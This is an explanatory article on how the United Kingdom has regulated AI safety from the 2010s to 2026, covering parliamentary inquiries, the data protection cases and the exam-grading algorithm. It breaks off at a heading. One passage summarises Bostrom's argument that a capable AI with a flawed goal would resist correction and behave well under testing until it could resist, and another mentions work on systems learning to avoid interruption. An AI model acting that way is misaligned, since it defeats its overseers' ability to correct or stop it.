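# How the United Kingdom has regulated AI safety, from the first inquiries to December 2026

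## How Britain makes rules for a technology, and what "AI safety" has meant there

AI safety regulation in the United Kingdom consists of the laws, codes, standards and informal arrangements that British governments have used since the early 2010s to try to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. No single Act of Parliament governs the technology. Regulators for medicines, vehicles, personal data and online services deal with it in their own fields, and since 2023 a state institute has tested the most capable models by agreement with the companies that build them. Seven prime ministers have held office in this period, and most of them produced an AI strategy, reorganised a department or did both.

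In a briefing for a debate on advanced AI, the House of Lords Library (2023) reported that AI had no agreed definition and described it broadly as computer systems that can perform tasks which normally require human intelligence. That covers both a bank's fraud detector and ChatGPT. "Frontier AI", a narrower term common in British policy from 2023, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a handful of companies make. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next, so an Act that specified in its own text which models count would soon cover the wrong ones unless it let ministers update the definition.

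### The ladder of instruments

British governments and regulators can act on a technology through instruments of very different legal force. Select committee reports have the least. Select committees are groups of MPs or peers who take evidence on a subject and publish recommendations, which ministers don't have to adopt. Ministers are expected to reply within two months, according to the procedural notes in UK Parliament's *Government response to the decision made by the Home Affairs Committee*. The reply is public, but it may reject every recommendation.

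Guidance is a regulator's or department's advice on what the law requires or what counts as good practice. According to the legal article *Judicial Review and Guidance*, it does not generally create legal obligations or rights by itself. But statutes increasingly specify how officials must consult on guidance and what it must contain, and the line between guidance and law has blurred. Even when guidance is not binding, a firm takes a risk by ignoring it if the regulator that issued it can fine the firm.

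A white paper sets out the government's plans, including laws it intends to pass. The British Institute of Human Rights' *How are laws made?* contrasts it with a green paper, which puts forward ideas for discussion. Whether a white paper ranks above guidance is arguable, since it changes nobody's duties. It does commit ministers politically to a course of action, as the 2023 white paper on AI did, but such a commitment can end when those ministers leave office.

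Companies, officials and other experts agree on technical standards through standards bodies. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A public buyer can require a standard without new legislation by refusing to buy products that don't meet it.

Statutory codes may contain the same advice as guidance, but courts have a duty to consider them. Section 127 of the Data Protection Act 2018, in the part headed *The Information Commissioner* (2018), covers the data protection regulator's codes. Either side in a case can put a code in evidence, and the court must take into account any provision that was in force at the time and is relevant to the question. The regulator has the same duty when it enforces the law. A company that departs from a code is not liable for that reason alone, but it should be prepared to explain how its approach complies with the law.

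Regulations, or secondary legislation, have the full force of law. Ministers make them under powers from an earlier Act. About three quarters go through the negative procedure, which the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes in its explainer *Secondary legislation*. The minister signs the text and lays it before Parliament, and it stands unless either House votes it down, usually within 40 days. Most of the rest go through the affirmative procedure, which requires both Houses to approve the text. Parliament has little control under either procedure. Members can seldom amend the text, and by the institute's count the Commons last rejected a negative instrument in 1979 and an affirmative one in 1978.

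An Act of Parliament ranks above Britain's other kinds of rules. It can create offences, let a regulator demand information or order a product off the market, and let ministers make regulations. Even an Act may not take effect for years, because Parliament often leaves ministers to decide when its provisions start.

One recent measure uses several of these instruments at once. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 let ministers require new codes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. Ministers then made regulations, in force from 12 May 2026, that require a code on AI and automated decision-making, meaning decisions a computer makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. UK Parliament's *Data Protection Act 2018 (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), the official record, lists the regulations under the negative procedure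 and shows that two scrutiny committees considered them on 19 and 20 May, a week after they took effect. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the regulations bind only the regulator and put no new duty on business. The firm did not expect the code to take effect until 2027. Meanwhile the ICO was consulting on ordinary guidance about automated decisions, so companies would have to rely mainly on guidance, the weaker instrument, for about two years after the Act.

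### How a bill becomes an Act

An Act starts as a bill in either the Commons or the Lords and goes through five stages in each House, which the Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament* sets out. First reading is a formality that makes the text public. At second reading members debate the principle, and a defeat there ends the bill for that session of Parliament, though no government bill had been defeated at this stage since 1986. A committee then goes through the text clause by clause, the whole House considers further changes at report stage, and third reading is usually a short final debate and vote.

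In the Commons, a government with a majority also has a majority on the committee, and ministers table almost all the amendments that succeed. Critics have more opportunity to challenge a bill in the Lords, where debate has no time limit and members can debate every amendment. The two Houses must then agree on one text, so they send amendments back and forth in a process known as "ping pong". If neither gives way, the bill falls, but under the Parliament Act 1911 the Commons can pass an identical bill in the next session and send it for royal assent, the monarch's formal approval, without the Lords' consent.

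All this takes parliamentary time, which is scarce, so rules on AI are often included in bills about something else. The power behind the ICO's AI code, for example, came from an Act on data. Backbenchers and peers can also introduce private members' bills. These go through the same stages, according to UK Parliament's *Stages for PMBs*, but seldom become law without government backing.

The government announces its main bills in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads out at the opening of each session, usually about once a year. The speech is a statement of intent. The Institute for Government's *King's Speech* notes that a government may also introduce bills the speech left out, and the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, says those bills follow the same procedure. The session that opened in May 2026 began with a programme from Keir Starmer's government. When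 Andy Burnham replaced him in July, he inherited that programme but could also introduce other bills.

### Bodies that ministers can rename, move or close

Ministers can set up a public body without any of this procedure, and they can abolish such a body without it too. *How to abolish a public body* (Dalton, Amos and Gill, 2023) compared six closures. The Hearing Aid Council, a regulator with a budget of £1.3 million a year, was created by an Act, and only another Act could abolish it. The council was too small to merit its own bill, so its staff had to get two sections into a larger health bill, and the whole process took five years. Public Health England was far larger but had not been set up by statute. The health secretary decided to abolish it in August 2020, during the pandemic, and it had closed by October 2021.

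Ministers can abolish a body created by statute, but they must first explain themselves to Parliament and win a vote, and the delay gives the body's defenders time to organise. The AI Safety Institute, which Rishi Sunak's government founded in November 2023, has had no such protection. Starmer's ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 and Burnham's ministers moved it in July 2026, both without an Act.

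Whole departments are nearly as easy to rearrange. The Institute for Government's *Machinery of government changes* describes few limits on a prime minister's power to reorganise them. The prime minister does not need Parliament's prior approval, and the order that usually follows takes effect unless members object. Responsibility for AI has moved between departments in this way. Under David Cameron, as The Spectator Australia recalled, the culture department was gradually taking on digital policy, while the business department was responsible for robotics.

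| Prime minister | In office | Department responsible for AI | Main AI document |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Cameron | 2010–2016 | Business, with a growing digital role for Culture | RAS 2020, a robotics strategy (2014) |
| Theresa May | 2016–2019 | Business and Culture jointly | AI Sector Deal (2018) |
| Boris Johnson | 2019–2022 | Business and Culture jointly | National AI Strategy (2021) |
| Liz Truss | September–October 2022 | Business and Culture jointly | None |
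| Rishi Sunak | 2022–2024 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), from February 2023 | White paper on AI regulation (2023) |
| Keir Starmer | 2024–2026 | DSIT | AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025) |
| Andy Burnham | From July 2026 | Cabinet Office for strategy and AISI; other work in two departments | Statement on the division of DSIT (2026) |

Burnham dissolved DSIT within days of taking office. Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, reported that the leader of the House of Lords set out the new structure in a written statement on 21 July. According to the UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office. Online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department, and science and emerging technology went to the business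 department. Another government announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, specifies that AISI is in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines the prime minister's staff with core Cabinet Office functions. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was also promoted. Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) calls his post cabinet-level in its title, but Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, adds that he attends cabinet without being a full member.

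In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop called the closure a mistake. She argued that DSIT could consider AI together with other technologies and the government's own digital services, whereas the new minister's duties straddle two departments, neither of which houses the Government Digital Service. But Gavin Freeguard, a specialist on government data quoted by Ball, listed low morale, perpetual restructuring and slow progress among DSIT's failings. Some of these problems may have come from setting up a new department. An official who helped to set up an earlier business department told the Institute for Government that the department took about two years to work as a single entity, and DSIT lasted little more than three.

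The effect on safety policy is mixed. AISI is now close to the prime minister, which should help it to be heard, but frontier models and online harm are overseen by ministers in different departments, and a chatbot can be a problem for both. Parliament had little say. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told Computer Weekly that she expected her committee to examine the closure in the autumn, after it had already happened and with no power to reverse it.

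### Five meanings of "safety"

The word "safety" has had such a broad meaning in British AI policy that two ministers could both promise it and mean unrelated things. A 2023 House of Lords Library briefing reproduced an unranked list of fifteen risks that the futurist Bernard Marr had written for *Forbes*, ranging from biased decisions and job losses to human extinction. The list had no separate entry for injury by a faulty machine, the oldest concern of safety law.

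That older concern is physical safety. A self-driving car may hit a pedestrian, and software that reads scans may miss a tumour. Britain had regulators for vehicles and medical devices long before either used AI, with established ways to approve products, record accidents and order recalls. These regulators have difficulty with software because it may change after approval.

Data protection lawyers have usually used "AI safety" to mean that decisions about people should be fair and lawful. A job applicant rejected by an automated system may have lost work because of an error or prejudice in the data, even though nobody is physically hurt. Arnold & Porter stress that responsibility falls on the organisation that uses the system to decide, even if it bought the tool from someone else. The ICO can fine an offender up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

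Ofcom, the communications regulator, is responsible for protecting people from harmful content under the Online Safety Act 2023. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for material that people post and share, so it is an awkward fit for chatbots that produce the material themselves.

Misuse covers the harm a person could do with a model's help, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The criminal law can punish the attacker afterwards, but it does less about the model, which the attacker may have used from abroad and which may give the same help to thousands of others. This meaning of AI safety became more prominent in February 2025, when AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. In a ministerial statement that month, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, linked mitigating AI's risks to national security and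 protection from crime, and presented it as a condition of economic growth.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without a malicious user or an ordinary defect, because a system might competently pursue an aim its makers did not intend.

These meanings call for rules at different stages. A vehicle inspector or a data regulator can act when somebody uses AI for a task that a particular law already covers. But a model can have dangerous knowledge or a tendency to resist correction before anyone has chosen a use for it, so a regulator who waits until then may act too late. When Burnham took office, no British regulator had a statutory power to examine a frontier model for either danger before its release.

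People in Britain argued publicly about losing control of AI years before officials took up the subject. DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 with the declared aim of building general intelligence, and Google bought it in January 2014. Later that year Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, and that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal from being changed. He concluded that a machine much more capable than people, with a goal even slightly wrong, would have reason to resist correction, and to behave well under test until it could resist successfully. Critics doubted that real systems would pursue fixed goals so single-mindedly. Because no such machine existed in 2014, a regulator had no product to inspect and no accident to investigate.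 The National AI Strategy of 2021 acknowledged the risk in passing, but no British public body had staff whose job was to test for it until the AI Safety Institute (AISI) was founded in 2023.

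## The first parliamentary inquiries and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and artificial intelligence in March 2016, after the government could not provide a short statement the committee had requested of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee collected 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind in London. It published its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, that October.

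### "Too soon" for rules

Much of the committee's chapter on ethics and law dealt with problems that researchers had not solved. One was verification, which means checking that a system does what its makers intended and nothing else. Engineers can test ordinary software against a specification, but a system that keeps learning after release may stop behaving as it did in the test. Innovate UK, the state innovation agency, told MPs that there was no clear way to verify such systems. Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, partly blamed his own field. He said researchers had pursued slightly better scores on well-defined tasks and had treated understanding the resulting algorithms as a secondary goal.

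As an example of bias, the committee cited a Google photo app that had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas the year before. Witnesses traced such errors to the data a system learns from, saying that a system trained mostly on white faces will be worse at recognising other faces. The Law Society warned against leaving accountability entirely to the courts, because judges can develop the law only after someone has been harmed.

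Witnesses disagreed about whether to regulate AI. Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK thought the country would probably need something like the Civil Aviation Authority for AI. Rob Buckingham, a roboticist, feared too much red tape at the wrong time, and techUK, which represents technology companies, said that early regulation could stifle innovation. The committee decided that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" but that scrutiny of AI had to begin at once. In WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), a copy of the committee's press notice, interim chair Tania Mathias said that AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots of Star Wars, but that the industry's own work on ethics did not absolve the government of responsibility.

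MPs proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to carry out the scrutiny, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Lawyers, philosophers and members of the public would sit on it alongside engineers. The commission would draw up principles and advise ministers on "any regulation required on limits to its progression", which could cover the development of AI as well as its use. Others had asked for more. Nesta, an innovation foundation, wanted a commission with powers like those of the old Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. Research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge suggested a "Warnock-style" inquiry, like Mary Warnock's examination of IVF in the early 1980s, which led to a statutory regulator for fertility clinics.

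### The academies' turn

According to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, the Turing Institute wrote to the committee on 21 October 2016, nine days after the report, to welcome the proposed commission. Ministers replied on 16 January 2017, a month later than is customary, and did not set up the commission. They said that the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academies for science and for the humanities, were already working on the subject. A minister had given much the same answer in December 2016 when asked whether the White House's recommendations on AI applied in Britain, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

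The two academics in charge of that work were pleased that the government would draw on expert advice (Royal Society, 2017). The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee complained in *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018) that the academies' joint report had covered important principles of data protection but had not addressed algorithms more generally.

Two other reports of 2017 had even less to do with regulation and gave ministers advice on expanding AI, although MPs had asked a year earlier for a body to consider limits on it. The Royal Society's study of machine learning proposed action on data, skills, business support and research. That October, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, a technology executive, published a review for the government, *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*. The Royal Society's *Response to 'Growing the Artificial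 Intelligence Industry in the UK'* (2017) praised the review for agreeing with several of the Society's own recommendations, including those on skills.

The Industrial Strategy white paper of November 2017 announced an industry-led AI Council, an Office for AI inside government to support it, and £9 million for a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

### The Lords and the "mundane" risks

By then the House of Lords was running its own inquiry, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat. It heard from 280 witnesses over nine months, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its report, *AI in the UK*, in April 2018. The committee had discussed superintelligent machines and decided that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Its members worried about old prejudices built into automated decisions, systems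 that nobody could explain, large companies' control of data, lost jobs and criminal misuse.

The peers thought an AI-specific law was inappropriate "at this stage". They argued that regulators who already knew a sector were best placed to deal with AI in it, and that a shared ethical framework would give some clarity in the meantime and could underpin legislation later. But regulators would need adequate resources and powers, and might have to ban opaque systems from sensitive uses if companies did not make them easier to understand. The committee also asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to settle whether existing law was adequate for cases where an AI system malfunctioned and caused harm.

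For the framework, the committee offered five principles:

- AI should be developed for the common good.
- It should be intelligible and fair.
- It should not diminish people's data rights or privacy.
- Citizens should have a right to the education they need to flourish alongside it.
- No AI should ever have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

None had legal force. The fifth would also have been very hard to apply, because showing that a system could not deceive people would have required verification methods that witnesses had told MPs did not exist.

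The peers also wanted a global summit in London to agree international norms. Rishi Sunak's government held a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. It was mainly about the dangers of the most advanced models, and the Lords had played these dangers down.

Ministers replied in June 2018. WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) describes the reply as broadly supportive, though it cautioned against overemphasising transparency. Ministers relied on the three new bodies to deal with the issues the Lords had raised. The peers returned to the subject in December 2020 with a short follow-up, *No Room for Complacency*. They still opposed cross-sector regulation and thought sector regulators were better placed to find gaps. In the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the digital minister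 took the warning in the peers' title seriously and said the AI Council had made similar points in its Roadmap.

### What the committees could have known

There was a good case for waiting to legislate. DeepMind's AlphaGo, the most celebrated AI system of 2016, had beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. A general Act would have needed duties for products that did not yet exist, and regulators would have needed tests that engineers had not yet invented to enforce them. The law on negligence and product liability already applied to AI, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, due to take effect in May 2018, gave people new protections against automated decisions. MPs expected these protections to help but were unsure how some of the provisions would work.

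On 24 May 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave evidence about more powerful AI systems to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. He reported that, in surveys of AI researchers, the average expert saw a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of it within the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it. He did not ask for a law, and told MPs that it was too early for definitive answers. He advised that any rules they made for the next few years should still work if systems became radically more capable, because arrangements tend to stick once they are in place.

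The chair, Nicola Blackwood, asked him whether it was too early for research on verifying such systems or whether too few people were doing it. He said it was mostly the latter. He would have considered it too early for most technologies, since research is easier once there is something to study, but he thought the possible effects of this one were extreme enough to justify starting early.

At one session of the inquiry, MPs brought up *Terminator*, *Star Trek* and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and Blackwood ended that part of the discussion by drawing everyone back from "the apocalyptic abyss". Yet the committee's 2016 report covered loss of control quite soberly, as an engineering problem in a passage on verification. It described work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on a way for people to interrupt an AI system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid the interruption. It also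 cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that researchers at Google, OpenAI and two American universities had published that June.

SCL's *AI*, an article written from the Lords committee's side, cited as background to the inquiry Elon Musk's remark that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and Stephen Hawking's that it could end the human race. A committee could reasonably discount such slogans, and the Lords gave more weight to evidence on misuse. They cited a report by 26 experts on malicious uses of AI, published two months before their own. They also recommended that research funders make applicants show they had considered how others might misuse their work.

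On this evidence the committees were right not to ask for a general Act. Parliament would probably have written one in 2018 around datasets and single-purpose algorithms, and it would have fitted the general-purpose models of the 2020s badly. The Lords' dismissal of superintelligence is harder to defend. A one-in-ten chance within about fourteen years is a strong reason to pay a few people to follow the question, even if it is a weak reason to legislate, and the peers made that work easier to neglect by calling the real risks mundane. Waiting made sense only if somebody was responsible for noticing when legislation was needed. The commission the MPs proposed could have done that cheaply, but ministers had the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation instead.

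### The life of the Centre

The white paper had promised a "world-first advisory body" that would review existing governance and advise ministers on the ethical and safe use of data and AI. The Centre started in 2018 under the culture department, without the power to demand information from companies or fine them. In their report on algorithms in May 2018, MPs wanted it to examine bias, evaluate audits and certification, and review how well each of the main regulators was overseeing algorithms in its sector. They noted that more than two years had passed since the committee first called for an oversight body.

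The government then planned to put the Centre on a statutory footing. MPs asked that the law also require the Centre to report to Parliament every year, so that they could judge its effectiveness. Ministers never introduced the legislation, so they could still close the Centre without a vote in Parliament.

In its early years the Centre reviewed policy. In 2020 it published studies of bias in algorithmic decisions and of online targeting, the use of personal data to decide what people see on the internet. Its focus then shifted to "enabling trustworthy innovation" when the culture department appointed a refreshed advisory board, according to the blog of the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, as the Centre was later renamed. That meant practical work such as a standard for disclosing the algorithms that public bodies use, and methods of assurance, or checking that AI systems work as claimed.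 This work was useful to organisations that had already decided to adopt AI, but it was different from advising on whether the country needed new law.

The government renamed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit on 6 February 2024. It said the new name highlighted the unit's role in developing tools for the adoption of AI, in support of innovation and economic growth (UK Government, 2024). A later minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that the remit had not changed with the name (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025). He may well have been right, since most of the change had come earlier.

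By then the unit had lost its outside advisers. Parallel Parliament's *Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024) records that in March 2024 an MP asked whether the government would appoint an advisory board. The minister, Julia Lopez, replied that the unit was a directorate of DSIT and could still hear from "former board members". The unit's 31 staff all worked for DSIT, whose AI policy an independent adviser might have wanted to criticise.

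The other two bodies from 2017 had also gone. The Office for AI, shared by the business and culture departments, had written the 2018 reply to the Lords with them. DSIT absorbed it, and UKAuthority reported that ministers dropped its name on the day they renamed the Centre. Ministers had asked the AI Council to champion research and a more diverse workforce, not to act as a watchdog. Its best-known work, the Roadmap of January 2021, urged ministers to adopt a national AI strategy, which they did that September. They disbanded the council in 2023.

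The Centre's successor, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, lasted less than a year under that name. Its *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), published in January, announced that the unit's work would pass to an expanded Government Digital Service and to DSIT's AI Opportunities Unit, and that staff would stop updating the blog. In July 2026 the Government Digital Service moved to the culture department, where the Centre had started eight years before.

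## Data protection law and the government's own algorithms

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation could only advise, but the ICO already had legal powers over any organisation in Britain that handled personal data, which AI developers tend to want in large amounts. The ICO ruled on its first well-known case involving an AI company, DeepMind, in July 2017, before the Centre existed.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

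In July 2015 doctors at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust approached DeepMind about building software with patient data. The result was Streams, a phone app to alert doctors to acute kidney injury, a condition linked to about 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. The trust began sending patient records that November. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, reconstructed what the trust had sent. The data included the result of every blood test from the previous five years, along with admissions, discharges and diagnoses, some of them unrelated to the kidneys, such as broken bones. The trust did not ask patients for permission or tell them about the transfer. DeepMind announced the app in February 2016 without mentioning the scale of the data, which *New Scientist* revealed two months later.

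The trust and DeepMind relied on implied consent, which lets the people treating a patient read the patient's notes without a signed form. They said that Streams was part of every patient's care. Powles and Hodson doubted this because, by the trust's own figure, about one in six in-patients had a kidney injury, and the records covered people who had never had the relevant blood test, had left the hospital years before or had died.

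DeepMind also said that Streams contained no machine learning. The app ran a formula that the NHS had published in 2014 and sent alerts to doctors' phones. The agreement with the trust was much wider, and would have let the company build diagnostic tools for any part of the body. Whether Streams counted as AI made little difference to the ICO, because data protection law applied to personal data whatever the software did with it.

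The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) announced that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998 by providing the records of around 1.6 million patients. Mishcon de Reya's *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017), a law firm's note, goes through the four duties involved:

- The trust had to use data fairly and lawfully, but patients did not know about the testing and it had no valid legal ground for it.
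- It could not use more data than it needed, and the ICO thought 1.6 million records neither necessary nor proportionate.
- It had to give patients enough information to exercise their rights, and did not.
- It needed a contract that held DeepMind to the minimum of data and to limited purposes, and the one it signed was too loose.

Mishcon de Reya had expected a fine near the maximum of £500,000. The ICO instead asked the trust to sign an undertaking, a formal promise that the regulator says is not a statutory power. The most likely reason, given in A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, is that the ICO could impose a fine only for a breach likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress", and it is hard to show that a kidney app did either. The ICO took no action against DeepMind because it had acted on the trust's instructions, and the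 1998 Act put the duties on whoever gave the instructions.

The trust promised to find a proper legal basis, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit. Doctors kept using Streams in the meantime. Two years later, the ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) reported that the trust had taken all three steps. The regulator now accepted that clinical testing had required large volumes of data for patient safety, a considerable change from its 2017 finding.

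Andrew Prismall, one of the patients, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million, but he lost and the patients received nothing. *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* (Evans, 2024) explains why. English procedure allows such a claim only if everybody in the group has the same interest, so his lawyers had to leave out anything that differed between patients, including distress. The court therefore judged the claim on the weakest case in the group, a patient who had been to hospital once, had minor details on file and had perhaps already posted about the visit online. The High Court decided in 2023 that such a person had no realistic claim, so the whole group's claim failed, and the Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024. As a result, a company that misuses a little data about each of a great many people has little risk of losing a lawsuit brought by them.

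### The right to a human decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the 1998 Act in May 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR raised the maximum fine and put some duties directly on companies in DeepMind's position. Its Article 22 covered decisions a computer makes alone.

Article 22 applied to a decision only if no person had taken a real part in it and it had legal or similarly serious effects, as a lender's refusal of a loan may well have. Such a decision was unlawful unless one of three exceptions applied. *A for algorithm or U for unfair?* (Amor, 2020) lists them: the lender needed the automated decision for a contract with the applicant, a law authorised it with suitable safeguards, or the applicant had given explicit consent. Even then, the applicant could put their side, challenge the result and ask for a human to review it.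 If a law authorised the decision, the Data Protection Act 2018 let the applicant demand that the lender reconsider it or take a new one that was not solely automated.

The first condition was the weak point, because an organisation could avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer suggested. That employee would technically be involved in the decision. The ICO said that human involvement had to be meaningful, so the reviewer needed the authority and knowledge to change the outcome.

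The regulator covered this in two pieces of guidance in 2020. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, written with the Alan Turing Institute and published that May, describes six kinds of explanation that a person might want: the reasons for the decision, who is responsible for it, what data was used, what was done to make the system fair, what was done to make it safe and accurate, and its likely effect on the person. It advises organisations to choose between them according to the setting, since a patient will probably care more about the accuracy of a diagnosis than a shopper will about the accuracy of an advertisement.

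*Guidance on AI and data protection* followed in July, for people who build and audit systems. It recommends that they assess the risks before they start, identify a legal basis for training a model separately from the basis for using it, and test for discrimination. It also notes that these aims can conflict. To check whether its software treats ethnic groups equally, a company may have to collect data on ethnicity, which the law treats as especially sensitive. Neither document was binding. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Algorithmic decision-making and the UK ICO's Guidance on AI* (2020) introduced the guidance to clients that September, and its first example was a scandal from a few weeks earlier.

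### Exam grades by formula

In March 2020 ministers had cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. They asked Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, to make sure that pupils still got grades and that the overall spread of results resembled earlier years. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved, and ranked the pupils in each subject. Their grades were generous, and Ofqual calculated in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) that they would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the main university entrance exam, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent. For larger classes, Ofqual therefore used the teachers' rankings but not their grades.

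The formula started from the results that a school's pupils had achieved in the same subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted them for how well the new class had done in GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, compared with earlier classes:

P = c + r(q − p)

P is the share of this year's class that will get a given grade or better, and c is the share of earlier pupils at the school who did. The term q is the share that national patterns would predict from the new class's GCSE results, and p is the same prediction for the earlier pupils. The last term, r, reduces the adjustment if many pupils' GCSE records are missing.

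Ofqual worked through an example with a class of 35. In earlier years, 42.7 per cent of the school's pupils had got a B or better. GCSE results predicted 43.7 per cent for the new class and 38.3 per cent for the old ones, and r was 0.89. The new share was therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5 per cent. That came to 16.6 pupils, so the top 17 in the teachers' ranking got at least a B. The same calculation put 3.1 per cent of the class, or about one pupil, below the lowest pass. The pupil ranked last therefore failed, even if the teachers thought that pupil worth a C, because the formula did not use their grades. A later step could still move borderline pupils up or down to fit national totals.

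When the results came out on 13 August, 39.1 per cent of A-level grades were lower than the teachers had proposed and 2.2 per cent were higher. Most of the changed grades had moved by a single grade, which can be enough to lose a student a university place. Around 1,400 had fallen by three grades or more, according to the Economics Observatory, a research website.

The formula also favoured independent schools, although it did not mention them. Past results are a poor guide to the grades of a small group, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades alone in the smallest classes and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15. Independent schools entered an average of 64 pupils for A levels, compared with 685 at sixth form colleges. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in independent schools and by 0.3 points in sixth form and further education colleges. Ofqual had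 checked for bias between social groups and reported no evidence of it. It had also tested the model's accuracy on the 2019 results, but assumed that teachers would rank their pupils correctly.

Article 22 of the GDPR looked like an obvious objection. Ofqual replied that no automated decision-making took place because teachers and exam board officers were involved, and the ICO repeated this in a statement reported by Computer Weekly. The ICO told worried pupils to complain to the exam boards first. *A-levels and data protection* (2020), a post on the specialist blog Information Rights and Wrongs, noted that Ofqual's own privacy assessment described "automated elements as well as human elements", and that nothing in the GDPR required people to complain elsewhere before the ICO would act. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons thought the amount of human intervention could determine whether Article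 22 applied. Teachers ranked the pupils, but it is hard to identify a person who decided that the pupil ranked 35th should fail.

No court ruled on the point. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old pupil, threatened Ofqual with judicial review on 14 August, partly on data protection grounds, according to Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual's exam algorithm* (2020). Three days later, after a weekend of protests, ministers and Ofqual withdrew the results and gave each pupil the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. The government's announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, cited anomalies that Ofqual had not anticipated, although Ofqual itself had published the share of lowered grades on results day. Public anger achieved in four days what a complaint to the ICO might not have achieved in a year. It was effective because hundreds of thousands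 of families got their results on the same morning, an advantage that people lack when an algorithm refuses them loans or benefits one at a time.

### Facial recognition in Cardiff

Two days before the A-level results, the Court of Appeal decided the first major British case on police use of facial recognition. South Wales Police had mounted cameras on vans and compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, usually of several hundred people. The system immediately deleted any face that didn't match. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed the cameras had captured him on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. The High Court rejected his challenge in 2019, but he won on appeal on three of his five grounds.

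The first was privacy. The European Convention on Human Rights lets police interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", which means under rules clear enough to prevent them from acting arbitrarily. The judges found that the force's policies gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to send the van.

The second concerned the impact assessment that data protection law requires for risky projects. The force had written one, but had wrongly assumed that it was not infringing anyone's right to privacy, so it had not properly assessed the risks to that right.

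Bridges also won on equality law. Public bodies have a duty to consider whether their actions might discriminate, and the force had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, but the judges held that commercial secrecy did not excuse the police from taking reasonable steps to check. They did not find that the software was biased. The equality ground probably matters most outside policing, because every public body that buys an AI system has the same duty.

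The court rejected the argument that the scanning was disproportionate, along with a technical objection to the force's paperwork. It explained how the police could use facial recognition lawfully, without ordering them to stop. South Wales Police rewrote its policies and resumed using the technology, and other forces have since adopted it on a much larger scale. The Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025, more than five years after the judgment.

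### A register of public algorithms

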